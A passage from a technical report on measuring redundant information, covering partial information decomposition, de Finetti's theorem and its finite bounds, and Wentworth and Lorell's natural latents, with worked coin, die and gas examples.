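| Sources and target | I_min | Pairwise | Common part | Relaxed common part | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit copy, target (X1, X2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared bit, target (X, Y) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy copy, target (X, Y) | 1 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
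| Noisy copy, target X | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Independent bits, target X1 AND X2 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.123 | 0.311 |

For the noisy copy, the last two measures fall from 0.531 bits to zero when the target grows from X to (X, Y). Y is an imperfect source about X, and someone who knows X could imitate Y by adding noise. But once Y is part of the target, the target also includes the noise in Y, and X carries no information about that noise. The noisy copy is a counterexample to Griffith and Ho's belief that extending the target could never lower their measure. Liardi and colleagues also list the measure as lacking this property.

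### Three sources and a negative atom

Under Williams and Beer's axioms, the order of the sources doesn't matter, the redundancy of a single source is its mutual information with the target, and adding a source never increases redundancy. Johannes Rauh and colleagues proved in *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) that no measure can satisfy both these axioms and the identity axiom while keeping every atom nonnegative.

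The sources in the counterexample are two independent fair bits, X1 and X2, and their exclusive-or, X3. The target is Z = (X1, X2, X3). Any two sources are independent and together determine the whole target, so the target is equivalent to that pair. The identity axiom therefore makes the redundancy of {1}{2} zero, and likewise for {1}{3} and {2}{3}.

For the collection {1}{23}, X2 and X3 together determine X1, so the full 1 bit that X1 reveals is redundant. Nothing below this collection has any redundancy, so its atom is 1 bit. The atoms of {2}{13} and {3}{12} are also 1 bit each, which brings the total for the three to 3 bits. But all three collections lie below {12}{13}{23}, whose redundancy is only 2 bits, the entropy of the target. The atom of {12}{13}{23} must then be 2 − 3 = −1 bit.

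Researchers have tried several ways out:

- They can accept negative atoms. Pointwise measures, such as the one in *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018), treat them as misinformation about the target.
- They can let redundancy depend on how the target is composed, so that renaming its values can change the result.
- They can stop deriving synergy from redundancy. Kolchinsky argues that the analogy with sets breaks down at this point, and defines synergy from a separate measure of the information in the union of the sources. For the noisy copy with target (X, Y), his redundancy measure would otherwise give a synergy of 1.469 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −0.531 bits.

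By March 2026, Liardi and colleagues counted at least 19 measures and found no consensus. They also proved that a long-sought axiom, the target chain rule, conflicts with Williams and Beer's axioms even for two sources. The rule would let people add up redundancy over the parts of a target as they do mutual information. Liardi and colleagues used an automatic theorem prover to look for the largest compatible sets of axioms. With two sources, dropping the chain rule makes the other 19 axioms compatible, but no existing measure satisfies all of them. Bertschinger and colleagues' measure comes closest, satisfying 16. Work on the Blackwell approach continues, and *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* appeared in October 2026.

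### A variable instead of an amount

Wentworth and Lorell's condition avoids much of this dispute because it has no outside target and tests a particular latent instead of assigning a number of bits to the sources.

The redundancy condition coincides with the common-part measure when the target is all the observables together. The Q that attains the maximum is then the largest exact redund, and the measure equals K, the entropy of that redund. When the target is Z = (X1, X2), Griffith and Ho's relaxed requirement I(Q;Z|X1) = 0 becomes I(Q;X2|X1) = 0, which is exact stochastic redundancy. The maximum is still K, because allowing noise in an exact redund can't add information about the observables.

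The other measures can be positive when no shared variable exists. In the AND example, X1 and X2 have the same statistical relation to the target, so the Blackwell measure counts all 0.311 bits that either provides as redundant. But if Alice reports X1 and Bob reports X2, their reports agree only half the time. A redund requires agreement in every case, so independent observables have only constant redunds. Allowing approximation changes little, because a constant is an exact mediator for independent observables. By the central theorem, a latent with 1 bit of entropy then has a total redundancy error of at least 1 bit.

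The Blackwell order may not single out what is redundant. According to *Non-Negative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, a later paper than Williams and Beer's similarly titled one, the order has no unique largest element below two sources when the target has more than two values. However, there is always a largest variable among those that are functions of each observable.

The common-part measure is zero for the noisy copy because it counts only exact redunds. Wentworth and Lorell also require a variable, but they allow some error, so X can still be an approximate redund if the noise is slight.

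There is also a connection that doesn't depend on choosing a measure. If the target is the latent itself, subtracting the first of Williams and Beer's equations from the third gives

I(Λ;X2|X1) = Unq2 + Syn.

The left side is a stochastic redundancy error, which measures everything X2 adds about Λ, alone or in combination with X1. If none of the parts is negative and both errors are at most ε, then at most 2ε bits of what the observables reveal about Λ are not redundant. Researchers therefore agree on when redundancy is complete, even though they disagree about how to measure partial redundancy. For the hidden bit in the noisy copy, each error is 0.171 bits. Bertschinger and colleagues' measure classifies those 0.171 bits as synergy, because two readings that agree are more convincing than one, and the other 0.702 bits as redundant.

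### Redundancy conditions on the lattice

A proposal from the online discussion of natural latents uses the lattice without the measures. In this proposal, Λ is a redund over a collection of sets of observables if each set by itself nearly determines Λ. Strong redundancy means that Λ is a redund over {1}{2}...{n}, the collection at the bottom of the lattice. Weak redundancy means that Λ is a redund over the collection of all sets that leave out one observable. A redund over one collection is also a redund over every collection above it, because each set in the higher collection contains a set from the lower one, which already nearly determines Λ. Strong redundancy therefore implies weak redundancy.

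The collections in between can describe latents that suit neither version. In the bicycle photograph with 20 patches, the error was 0.5 bits for single patches and almost zero for sets of 19, and for all sets of five it is 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031 bits. Unlike two sets of 19, two sets of five can have no patches in common, so the central theorem applies with just two redundancy errors, however many patches the photograph has.

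The exclusive-or example is also no longer paradoxical. The largest exact redund over {1}{23} is X1, and over {2}{13} and {3}{12} it is X2 and X3 respectively. Over {12}{13}{23}, it is the record of all three bits. Each of the first three redunds has 1 bit of entropy and the record has 2 bits, which is consistent because any two of the bits determine the third. The negative atom appeared only because the decomposition added the three 1-bit amounts as if they were separate.

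The proposal favors collections with many small sets. It suggests combining this preference with mediation to define Pareto-optimal natural latents, which cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. These latents could then be added to the observables, so that higher-level latents could be functions of lower-level ones. The main application is to agents who see different but overlapping parts of the world. Each set in the collection would contain what one agent observes, and a redund over the collection would be something every agent could work out. The proposal has no theorems so far, and the lattice is so large (7,579 collections for five observables) that anyone using it would have to choose which collections to examine.

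## The parameter of an exchangeable sequence

The coin and dice examples so far assumed a hidden bias, but it need not be assumed. In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that if the order of an infinite series of observations doesn't matter, there is always a hidden parameter given which the observations are independent. An infinite part of the series determines this parameter exactly. With finite data, the parameter is still an exact mediator, but its redundancy error can be hard to reduce.

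### De Finetti's theorem

Random variables X1, ..., Xn are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. An infinite sequence is exchangeable if its first n variables are exchangeable for every n. For coin flips, this means the probability of a series depends only on how many heads it contains.

Exchangeable variables can depend on one another. Suppose an urn contains one red and one black ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The probability of red, red, black is ½ × ⅔ × ¼ = 1/12, and the probability of black, red, red is ½ × ⅓ × ½ = 1/12. Each draw changes the odds for the next, but the probability of a sequence doesn't depend on the order of its colours.

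De Finetti's theorem covers any infinite exchangeable sequence of 0s and 1s. There is a unique probability distribution μ over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every n,

P(x1, ..., xn) = ∫ ∏ Qp(xi) dμ(p),

where Qp gives 1 the probability p and 0 the probability 1 − p. The sequence therefore has the same distribution as flips of a coin whose bias p came from μ. For the urn, μ is uniform, and ∫ p²(1 − p) dp is indeed 1/12. The urn contains no biased coin, but the proportion of red draws settles down to a limit, and that limit acts as the bias.

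*Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) reviews the theorem and its many extensions. Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended it to observations with much more general values, so the parameter is a probability distribution instead of one number. For a die, it consists of six probabilities that add up to 1. Statisticians have used the theorem to defend the subjective view of probability, because anyone who thinks the order of the observations is irrelevant has to bet as if there were an unknown bias with a prior distribution.

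The parameter p is an exact mediator because the observations are independent given p. Unlike Suppes and Zanotti's artificial mediator, it also gives every observation the same distribution.

### Recovery from infinite blocks

Let X1 be all the odd-numbered flips in an infinite exchangeable sequence and X2 all the even-numbered ones. Given the bias Λ, the law of large numbers guarantees that the frequency of heads in each block converges to Λ with probability 1. Λ is therefore a function of X1 and also a function of X2, which makes it an exact redund. The same is true of any infinite subsequence, as long as nobody looks at the outcomes when choosing it. (The subsequence of heads would always suggest a bias of 1.)

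The bias is thus an exact natural latent over the two blocks, and any mediator Bob uses for them determines it. Finite blocks have no exact natural latent if μ leaves the bias uncertain and never equal to 0 or 1, because every pair of blocks is then possible, as it was for the noisy copy.

### Finite exchangeable sequences

The theorem can fail for finite sequences. Gavalakis and colleagues repeat an example from the statistician Persi Diaconis that amounts to drawing both balls from an urn with one ball marked 0 and one marked 1. The outcomes 01 and 10 each have probability ½, so the draws are exchangeable. If they were flips of a coin with a random bias p, the averages of p² and (1 − p)² would both have to be zero, because two equal draws never occur. This is impossible, since p would have to be both 0 and 1.

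Two flips of a coin with an unknown bias have a covariance equal to the variance of the bias, which can't be negative. Draws from an urn without replacement are negatively correlated, because taking out a ball makes another of the same kind less likely.

The example still has an exact natural latent, X1. The second draw is always the opposite of the first, so X1 is a function of either draw and mediates between them. The only problem is that the two draws cannot begin a longer exchangeable sequence, because a third binary draw could not differ from both.

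If k observations are the first part of a long enough exchangeable sequence, de Finetti's theorem holds approximately. Diaconis and David Freedman proved the standard bounds in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). They measured how far the first k of n observations are from the closest mixture of independent, identically distributed ones. The variation distance, which is twice the largest difference in the probability of any event, is at most

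2ck/n,

where c is the number of values an observation can take, or k(k − 1)/n if c is infinite. For the first 10 of 1,000 coin flips, the distance is at most 0.04, so no event's probability is off by more than 0.02. Diaconis and Freedman also gave examples to show that neither rate can be improved.

Their proof compares two ways of drawing balls from an urn. Given the number of heads in the n flips, all orders are equally likely, so the first k flips are like k draws without replacement from an urn with n balls. Draws with replacement from the same urn would be independent, and they have nearly the same distribution when k is much smaller than n. Averaging over the number of heads gives the required mixture, whose parameter is the frequency of heads in all n flips.

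Later proofs measure the distance by KL divergence, which connects them directly to the mediation error. Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Proof of a Finite de Finetti Theorem*, condition on the number of heads in all n flips and bound the information that each of the first k flips then gives about the later flips among those k. These amounts sum exactly to the mediation error of the number of heads over the first k flips. Their second proof, in *Information in probability* (2022), covers any finite set of values and uses an approach from statistical mechanics. Berta, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2023), in *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems*, obtain a tighter bound with an argument from quantum information theory.

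The review by Gavalakis and colleagues also covers a bound by Johnson, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis with the best possible dependence on k and n for a fixed set of values, and one by Song, Attiah and Yu that doesn't depend on the number of values. The formulas below are in nats (1 nat is about 1.443 bits), and the last column gives their values in bits for the first 10 of 1,000 coin flips.

| Bound | Formula | First 10 of 1,000 flips |
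|---|---|---|
| Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis, binary values | 5k² ln n / (n − k) | 5.0 |
| Berta and colleagues | k(k − 1) H(X1) / (2(n − k − 1)) | 0.046 |
| Johnson, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis | (c − 1)k(k − 1) / (2(n − 1)(n − k + 1)) | 0.00007 |
| Song, Attiah and Yu | ln(nᵏ(n − k)!/n!) | 0.065 |

The first bound is nearly useless at this size, but it was meant to show that elementary tools are enough for a proof. For coins, the last bound is much weaker than the third because it must also hold for an urn in which every ball is different, where it is tight. In their review, Gavalakis and colleagues extend this last bound to observations with arbitrary values.

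### The redundancy error of an unknown bias

De Finetti's theorem provides a mediator but doesn't measure how well a finite block of data reveals it. To calculate this, suppose a coin's bias Λ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and let X1 and X2 be two blocks of n flips. The figures below are this report's own calculations, not published results.

Let J(n) be the information that n flips give about Λ. With a uniform prior, every number of heads from 0 to n is equally likely, and given k heads, all C(n, k) orders are equally likely. When the bias is known, each flip has an average entropy of 1/(2 ln 2) = 0.721 bits. Therefore

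J(n) = log₂(n + 1) + (1/(n + 1)) Σ log₂ C(n, k) − 0.721n,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to n. The flips are independent given Λ, so the mediation error is zero. The stochastic redundancy error and the information shared by the blocks are

I(Λ;X2|X1) = J(2n) − J(n),

I(X1;X2) = 2J(n) − J(2n).

For single flips, J(1) = 0.279 bits and J(2) = 0.476 bits. The redundancy error is 0.197 bits, more than twice the 0.082 bits that the flips share.

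| Flips in each block | J(n) | Redundancy error | Shared information | Error as a share of shared information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.279 | 0.197 | 0.082 | 241% |
| 10 | 1.232 | 0.423 | 0.809 | 52% |
| 100 | 2.742 | 0.489 | 2.253 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4.381 | 0.499 | 3.883 | 13% |

The error increases toward half a bit as the amount of data grows. This is because n flips determine the bias to within roughly 1/√n, so the number of distinguishable biases grows in proportion to √n. The information the flips provide about the bias therefore grows as log₂ √n = ½ log₂ n, and doubling the data always adds about half a bit.

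Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron proved the general result in 1990. For a smooth model with d free parameters, the information that n observations give about the parameters grows as (d/2) log n. *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* (2026) attributes this term to not knowing the parameter. A six-sided die has five free probabilities, so the redundancy error for two long blocks of rolls approaches 2.5 bits.

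The half bit is information about the fine detail of the bias. If each block grows from 1,000 flips to 4,000, it provides one more bit about the bias, but the other block can still refine the estimate by half a bit. With infinite blocks there is nothing left to refine, so the error is exactly zero. De Finetti's theorem and the law of large numbers therefore don't imply that the error is small for large finite blocks.

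Whether an error of half a bit is acceptable depends on the errors of the alternative latents. With 10 flips per block, a constant latent has a total error of 0.809 bits (the shared information), and the bias has 0.846. From 11 flips per block onwards, the bias has the lower total. At 1,000 flips per block, its total is 0.997 bits, compared with 3.883 for the constant.

Bayesian statisticians have studied the same error as the difference between what data reveal about a parameter and what they reveal about future data. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2011), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, show that when observations are independent given the parameter, the predictive information is only part of the information about the parameter. In this notation,

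I(Λ;X1) − I(X1;X2) = I(Λ;X1|X2).

The right-hand side is a redundancy error. Ebrahimi and colleagues find that, for many common models, the gap between the information a sample gives about the parameter and about a single new observation grows rapidly with the sample size. A thousand coin flips give 4.38 bits about the bias but only 0.28 bits about the next flip, because the next flip is uncertain even when the bias is known. The gap stays near half a bit only if the number of future observations grows with the number of past ones.

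The total error is larger when the blocks differ in size. If 1,000 flips are split into blocks of 100 and 900, the larger block provides 1.64 bits of information about the bias beyond what the smaller one provides, and the smaller provides 0.08 bits beyond the larger. The two errors total 1.72 bits, compared with 0.99 for two blocks of 500.

### A coin with only two possible biases

The half bit disappears if the possible biases are clearly separated. Suppose a box contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin, with biases of 0.3 and 0.7, and someone picks a coin and flips it in two blocks of n flips each.

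| Flips in each block | Redundancy error, any bias from 0 to 1 | Redundancy error, bias of 0.3 or 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.423 | 0.206 |
| 100 | 0.489 | 0.00006 |
| 1,000 | 0.499 | 2 × 10⁻³⁹ |

Here too, the error rises at first as the blocks get longer. Ten flips leave 0.322 bits of uncertainty about which coin it is, and ten more remove 0.206 bits of that. But once a block is long enough to identify the coin, a second block adds almost no information about it. For long blocks, the error falls exponentially, with each extra flip multiplying it by about 2√(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.917.

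The deterministic error H(Λ|X1) falls in the same way, since two long blocks together leave almost no doubt about the coin. At 100 flips per block, the kind of coin is an excellent natural latent even by the stricter definition. The kind of coin has 1 bit of entropy, and the mutual information between the blocks is almost exactly 1 bit.

A continuous bias has to be rounded for its deterministic error to be finite, and rounding trades redundancy error against mediation error. The two-coin box needs no rounding because its bias can only be 0.3 or 0.7.

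### Two halves or 1,000 single rolls

In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell call their error bound for a die's bias "quite poor" when each of 1,000 rolls is a separate observable, because the bound grows with the number of observables. They expect a much better bound if the first 500 rolls are treated as one observable and the last 500 as the other.

When the mediator is exact and the redund has no side channels to it, the central theorem bounds what the redund adds about the data by the sum of its stochastic redundancy errors, one for each observable. For 1,000 flips of a coin with a uniform prior, treating each flip as an observable gives errors of J(1000) − J(999) = 0.00072 bits each and a bound of 0.72 bits. Treating each half of the flips as an observable gives errors of J(1000) − J(500) = 0.497 bits each and a worse bound of 0.99 bits. The bound for single flips does not grow with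 their number because each error shrinks in proportion, as it did for the 24 noisy measurements. For a six-sided die with a uniform prior, the bounds are about 3.6 bits for single rolls and 4.9 bits for halves.

The deterministic version gives the opposite result. Let the redund be the first binary digit of the bias, which shows whether the coin favours heads. Given 999 flips, 0.041 bits of uncertainty about this digit remain on average. The bound for single flips is 1,000 × 0.041 = 41 bits, which is useless for a latent with at most 1 bit of entropy. Each half of the flips leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty, so the bound for two halves is 0.12 bits.

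Most of the 0.041 bits would remain even after we saw the last flip, and the bound for single flips counts them 1,000 times. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper defines redundancy deterministically, so their advice suits that definition, provided the bias is rounded. The advice does not apply to the stochastic condition in their 2023 post.

### Why observed frequencies fail

After 1,000 flips, the frequency of heads usually differs from the bias by less than 0.03. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the frequency still fails both the mediation and redundancy conditions when each variable is a single flip, so it can't replace the bias.

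For the coin, the exact count and any 999 flips determine the remaining flip, so the weak redundancy errors of 0.722 bits per flip add up to 722 bits. The mediation error is 4.86 bits, because the flips are no longer independent once the count is fixed.

A bias resampled from the posterior distribution given all 1,000 flips has zero mediation error and a weak redundancy error of 0.00072 bits per flip, a thousandth of the frequency's error.

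The difference arises because the draw has random error and the exact frequency does not. For a nearly fair coin, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.016, equivalent to 16 heads in 1,000 flips. Changing one flip moves the centre of the posterior by about 0.001, so a single draw reveals almost nothing about whether the last flip was heads. Wentworth and Lorell stress that the small uncertainty in the latent is essential, and that the subtlest mistakes people make with natural latents tend to involve it.

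The frequency still has large errors when the flips are split into two blocks of 500. Subtracting the number of heads in the first block from the overall number gives the number in the second block, which has 5.58 bits of entropy given the first. The frequency's redundancy error is therefore 5.58 bits for either block, compared with 0.497 for the sampled bias. Its mediation error is 4.58 bits.

Yet the same frequency serves as the parameter in the finite versions of de Finetti's theorem, which use it to explain only a few of the flips. For the first 10 of 1,000 flips, the frequency in the whole series has a mediation error of at most 0.00007 bits, because knowing the total leaves the 10 almost independent when the other 990 are unknown. As the group being explained grows towards the full 1,000, fewer flips remain outside it, so the known total constrains the group more tightly and the error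 rises to 4.86 bits.

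## From information at a distance to redundancy

The distance between two observations doesn't matter in an exchangeable sequence. Wentworth's first definition of abstraction depended entirely on distance, and he took three years and two intermediate versions to remove that dependence.

### What one part of a system reveals about distant parts

Someone who types "4+3" into a computer and wants to predict what will appear on the screen can ignore the exact voltages in the processor. Those voltages affect things more than a few microns away only through the numbers they represent. An astronomer who predicts the sun's path can likewise treat every other star as a point, because only the star's total mass, momentum and centre of mass matter at that distance.

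Wentworth (2020), in *Public Static*, generalised from examples like these. Let X be one part of a system, Z the variables near it, and Y anything further away. Z is noisy, so it wipes out most of the detail in X before that detail can affect Y. A summary f(X) is an abstraction of X if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) for every Y that doesn't overlap X or Z.

He had started from the more general idea of choosing a set of questions about a system and keeping only the information that affects their answers. But anything can count as an abstraction if the questions are chosen to suit it. The sentence "I am going to play tennis" perfectly summarises a person and their surroundings if the only questions allowed are those it helps to answer. Restricting the questions to ones about distant variables prevents people from choosing them this way.

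If X1, ..., Xn are all far apart, the definition implies that

P(X1, ..., Xn | f1(X1), ..., fn(Xn)) = ∏ P(Xi | fi(Xi)).

This is the mediation condition, with the list of all summaries as the latent. The 2020 definition has no counterpart to the redundancy condition, because each part has its own summary and the summaries need not agree. If the two bits of the noisy copy were far apart, f(X) would have to be X itself, since the two values of X imply different predictions about Y. Every distribution therefore has abstractions in the 2020 sense, although many have no natural latent.

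The 2020 account also had a causal version, in which the summary has to predict the effects of interventions. A driver planning a trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles can decide which highway to take and roughly when to reach it before choosing the local streets, because any route to the highway has the same consequences for the rest of the trip. The later definitions drop this requirement and use only the joint distribution of the observables, which doesn't determine what would happen if someone changed one of them.

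### The telephone theorem

The 2020 definition does not specify what kind of information survives at a distance. The natural candidate for f(X) is the whole conditional distribution P(Y | X), but it is too general to be much use in a computation. In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) looked for something narrower by modelling the world as a game of telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line.

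M0 is the original message. Each later message depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, so M0 → M1 → M2 → ... is a Markov chain. In a physical system, the messages are nested Markov blankets, layers of variables that each separate everything inside from everything outside. For example, if someone tries to measure a toaster's temperature from across the room, the layers are shells of air around the toaster.

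Repeating a message can't add information about the original, so I(M0;Mn) never increases. It can't fall below zero either. If it is finite to begin with, it must approach some limit, and the later steps lose almost nothing. The theorem describes a step that loses exactly nothing. I(M0;Mn+1) equals I(M0;Mn) if and only if there are functions fn and fn+1 such that

fn(Mn) = fn+1(Mn+1) with probability 1, and P(M0 | Mn) = P(M0 | fn(Mn)).

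The first equation is a deterministic constraint between neighbouring layers, or in later terminology an exact redund over them. The second means that the constraint's value contains all the information Mn carries about M0. In the game, the words soon become unrecognisable, but the length of the message survives if every player preserves it.

One function that always works is the posterior distribution of M0 given Mn. A commenter on the post called the mathematics "pretty tautological" because keeping P(M0 | Mn) is enough to predict M0 from Mn, and these distributions eventually converge. The commenter wanted a way to find quantities such as a gas's pressure or a box's volume, but saw no general method for doing so.

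The theorem also assumes that the loss stops completely at some step, but it may only keep shrinking. In Wentworth's own example, someone cuts two new pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, cuts two copies of each new piece, and so on. Every cut adds an independent error with variance σ². No layer ever determines the next, but the average length in layer n measures the original length with error variance σ²(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which stays below σ². If the original length is normally distributed, also with variance σ², the first layer gives 0.79 bits about it, the second gives 0.61, and later layers approach 0.5. The averages of neighbouring layers grow closer together, so the constraint holds only in the limit.

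The strings also show, as the same commenter noticed, that the theorem doesn't provide one summary that works for everything far away. The theorem keeps M0 fixed and moves the other end away. One average is enough to predict the original string, but the fifth layer has 32 strings, and the fiftieth contains a separate noisy measurement of each, so predicting the fifth layer from the fiftieth takes 32 averages.

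### One bit that lasts and one that fades

A chain with a two-bit state is simple enough to analyze exactly. Let Mt = (C, Bt), where C and B0 are independent fair bits. C never changes, while B flips with probability 0.1 at each step. The observables are the first state, X1 = M0, and the state T steps later, X2 = MT.

Each step multiplies the correlation between B and its starting value by 0.8, so BT equals B0 with probability (1 + 0.8ᵀ)/2. The two observables therefore share

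I(M0;MT) = 1 + [1 − h((1 − 0.8ᵀ)/2)] bits.

The first term comes from C and the bracketed term from B. As T grows, the bracketed term goes to zero and only the lasting bit remains. The constraint in the telephone theorem is f(Mt) = C.

C is also a latent over X1 and X2. Either state determines C, so its redundancy errors are zero at any distance. Its mediation error is the bracketed term. The table compares C with another latent, a copy of X1, which is always an exact mediator but becomes harder to recover from X2 as the distance grows.

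| Steps T | Information shared | Mediation error of C | Uncertainty about M0 given MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.531 | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| 2 | 1.320 | 0.320 | 0.680 |
| 5 | 1.079 | 0.079 | 0.921 |
| 10 | 1.008 | 0.008 | 0.992 |
| 20 | 1.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

After one step, B is the noisy copy again, and the whole state is a slightly better latent than C. From two steps onwards C is better, and over long distances each further step multiplies C's error by about 0.64. C is the same at every distance, but the noise removes the other dependence between the observables, until C accounts for nearly all the dependence that remains.

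### What survives when the observables are redrawn

The telephone theorem gives a separate summary for each way of drawing the layers. A gear, for instance, can be divided into nested layers around any point, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that all these divisions lead to the same summary. In February 2022, Wentworth proposed a definition that doesn't depend on the layers. He started by observing that any small patch of a gear's metal is enough to determine how fast the gear is rotating.

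The definition uses a random process. Start with the actual values X(0) of all the observables. At each step, pick one observable, discard its value and draw a new one from its distribution given all the others, P(Xi | X−i). (Resampling in the earlier sections redrew only the latent.) After a very long time, the values are X(∞). F(X) contains the redundant information if

P(X(∞) | X(0)) = P(X(∞) | F(X(0))).

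Suppose the observables are the genomes of many people. If we discard one genome and redraw it using the rest, the positions where everyone agrees stay the same. If a tenth of the others have a mutation, the new genome has it about a tenth of the time, regardless of whether the discarded one did. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) point out in *Natural Abstractions* that this is essentially Gibbs sampling, a standard method for drawing samples from a complicated distribution. Statisticians normally want the samples to stop depending on the starting point quickly, but Wentworth was interested in whatever makes that dependence persist.

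With two observables, the process is a game of telephone. If we redraw the two bits of the noisy copy in turn, starting with X, the bit drawn at step k matches the original Y with probability (1 + 0.8ᵏ)/2. After 20 redraws, the latest bit carries about 0.0001 bits of information about the original Y, just like the fading bit in the chain. If one observable is a coin flip and the other is a perfect written record of it, every redraw gives the same value, so the process never loses the bit.

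This is close to the later redundancy condition. A function F(X) survives indefinitely only if redrawing an observable can never change it. It must therefore be a function of X−i for every i, which is exact weak redundancy. For two observables, the largest such function is the connected block of the probability table that Gács and Körner used.

Mediation appeared in the 2022 account as a theorem. If B1, B2, ... are nested Markov blankets that don't overlap, then

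I(B1;Bn | F(X)) → 0 as n → ∞,

and the same F works for every such series of blankets. The argument is that only deterministic constraints between layers can carry information far, and any value that two separate layers both determine also survives the redrawing. Once someone knows how fast the gear is turning, the rattling of one patch reveals nothing about a patch far away.

This gain depended on having infinitely many variables. In a finite system where every combination of values is possible, the process eventually loses all information about its starting values. The outcome also depends on whether the number of variables or the number of rounds goes to infinity first. Suppose the variables are the length of a stick and N measurements of it, each with a standard deviation of σ. If every round redraws the length and then all the measurements, the average measurement drifts by about σ√(2T/N)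 in T rounds. With 10,000 measurements, the drift is 0.1σ after 50 rounds and σ after 5,000, so whether the process conserves the length depends on how many rounds it runs. Wentworth left these problems to mathematicians and expected his proofs to contain subtle errors.

### Errors in place of limits

Even so, Wentworth thought at the time that he had basically proved that, in most physical systems, a small summary contains all the information that is relevant far away. Chan and colleagues objected that the theorems concern infinite limits while people use abstractions in finite systems, and that no theorem supported several main claims. They also found that Wentworth had stated most of his definitions and proofs only informally, and they supplied a formal proof of the telephone theorem.

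Wentworth accepted both objections. He said intuitions from physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as if they implied small summaries. They don't, since a chain that copies a million-bit file without error conserves a million bits. He also said the finite case was harder than he had expected.

A small change to the two-bit chain shows why the finite case matters. Suppose C flips with probability 0.001 at each step. Both bits then disappear in the limit, so the limit alone doesn't distinguish them, but they are very different at moderate distances. After nine steps, the starting value of C has a mediation error of 0.013 bits and a redundancy error of 0.074 bits, for a total of 0.087, the lowest at any distance. The total is higher at shorter distances because B is still informative, and at longer ones because the final state contains less information about C's starting value.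 After 1,000 steps, it contains only 0.013 bits.

In May 2023, Wentworth proved a theorem that requires finitely many steps rather than a limit, for variables that interact only with their neighbours in a graph. It treats the observables X as the result of running the redrawing process for T steps from an earlier state X(0) with the same distribution. Each step may redraw several variables at once, provided no two are neighbours. Given X(0), any sets of variables at least 2T links apart are exactly independent, because an influence travels at most one link per step. However, the mediator X(0) is a complete second copy of the system, and X may carry little information about it.

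The natural latent conditions followed later in 2023. Wentworth and Lorell replaced the infinite limits with errors in bits, which for two observables are I(X1;X2|Λ), I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2). The conditions require no graph or notion of distance. They also work for just two variables, which is surprising because Wentworth had told Chan and colleagues earlier that year that he did not expect any definition of redundancy to have the right properties in small systems. He had dismissed partial information decomposition because it deals with such systems.

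Part of the telephone theorem follows from the new conditions as a special case. In a chain M0 → M1 → ... → Mn, any layer Mk between the ends is an exact mediator for them. By the central theorem,

H(Λ|Mk) ≤ H(Λ|M0) + H(Λ|Mn).

A latent that is nearly readable at both ends is therefore nearly readable at every layer in between, and the bound doesn't grow with the number of layers.

The drawback is that a natural latent may not exist. The telephone theorem and the redrawing process apply to any system that meets their assumptions, even if no information survives. The natural latent conditions only test a candidate that someone has already proposed. In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell still picture the observables as separated in space or time, although their proofs don't need this. The conditions rely on someone's choice of observables, where the earlier results relied on distance.

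### The temperature of a gas

A box of gas is an example at nearly every stage. In *The Telephone Theorem*, the layers are snapshots of all the molecules at successive moments. Collisions quickly amplify even tiny uncertainty about any molecule, so the only information that lasts is about conserved quantities, such as the gas's energy, number of molecules and volume. In the 2023 version, the observables are two distant chunks of gas at equilibrium, and the natural latent is pressure and temperature together. The 2025 paper uses temperature alone, which is enough only if the density is known, because otherwise the chunks would also share information about the density.

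We can derive both conditions for an idealised gas. Suppose the molecules never interact, the density is known, and the box is much larger than the chunks. At temperature τ, each component of a molecule's velocity has an independent normal distribution with variance kτ/m, where m is the molecule's mass and k is Boltzmann's constant. Mediation holds because the model assumes independent molecules and the chunks contain different ones, so the chunks are exactly independent given τ.

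Measuring every velocity in a chunk of N molecules would give the temperature to within a relative error of about √(2/(3N)). At 300 K, that is about 0.24 degrees for a million molecules. A cubic millimetre of gas at atmospheric pressure has about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ molecules, so the error is about 1.6 millionths of a degree.

Temperature is still not an almost perfect natural latent in bits. If the temperature could be anywhere in a 100-degree range, two chunks of one cubic millimetre each share about 23 bits of information. Like a coin's bias, the exact temperature has a stochastic redundancy error of about half a bit for each chunk, however large the chunks are. Rounding the temperature to a tenth of a degree nearly removes this error, but the chunks still share about 13 bits given the rounded temperature. So a thermometer reading is a good redund but a poor mediator between chunks that someone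 could measure molecule by molecule.

For real molecules, which collide and attract one another, the claim rests on physical intuition. Wentworth and Lorell say that distant chunks are independent to a very tight approximation given pressure and temperature, but they don't calculate the error. The error depends on how quickly correlations weaken with distance. Near the critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, correlations extend much further than in a thin gas. The argument from collisions is also informal. Wentworth doesn't prove that his list of conserved quantities is complete, and says he would add any other constraint that turned up.

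The theorems show only that if temperature and pressure nearly meet both conditions, any other mediator, such as the complete history of all the gas in between, nearly determines them.

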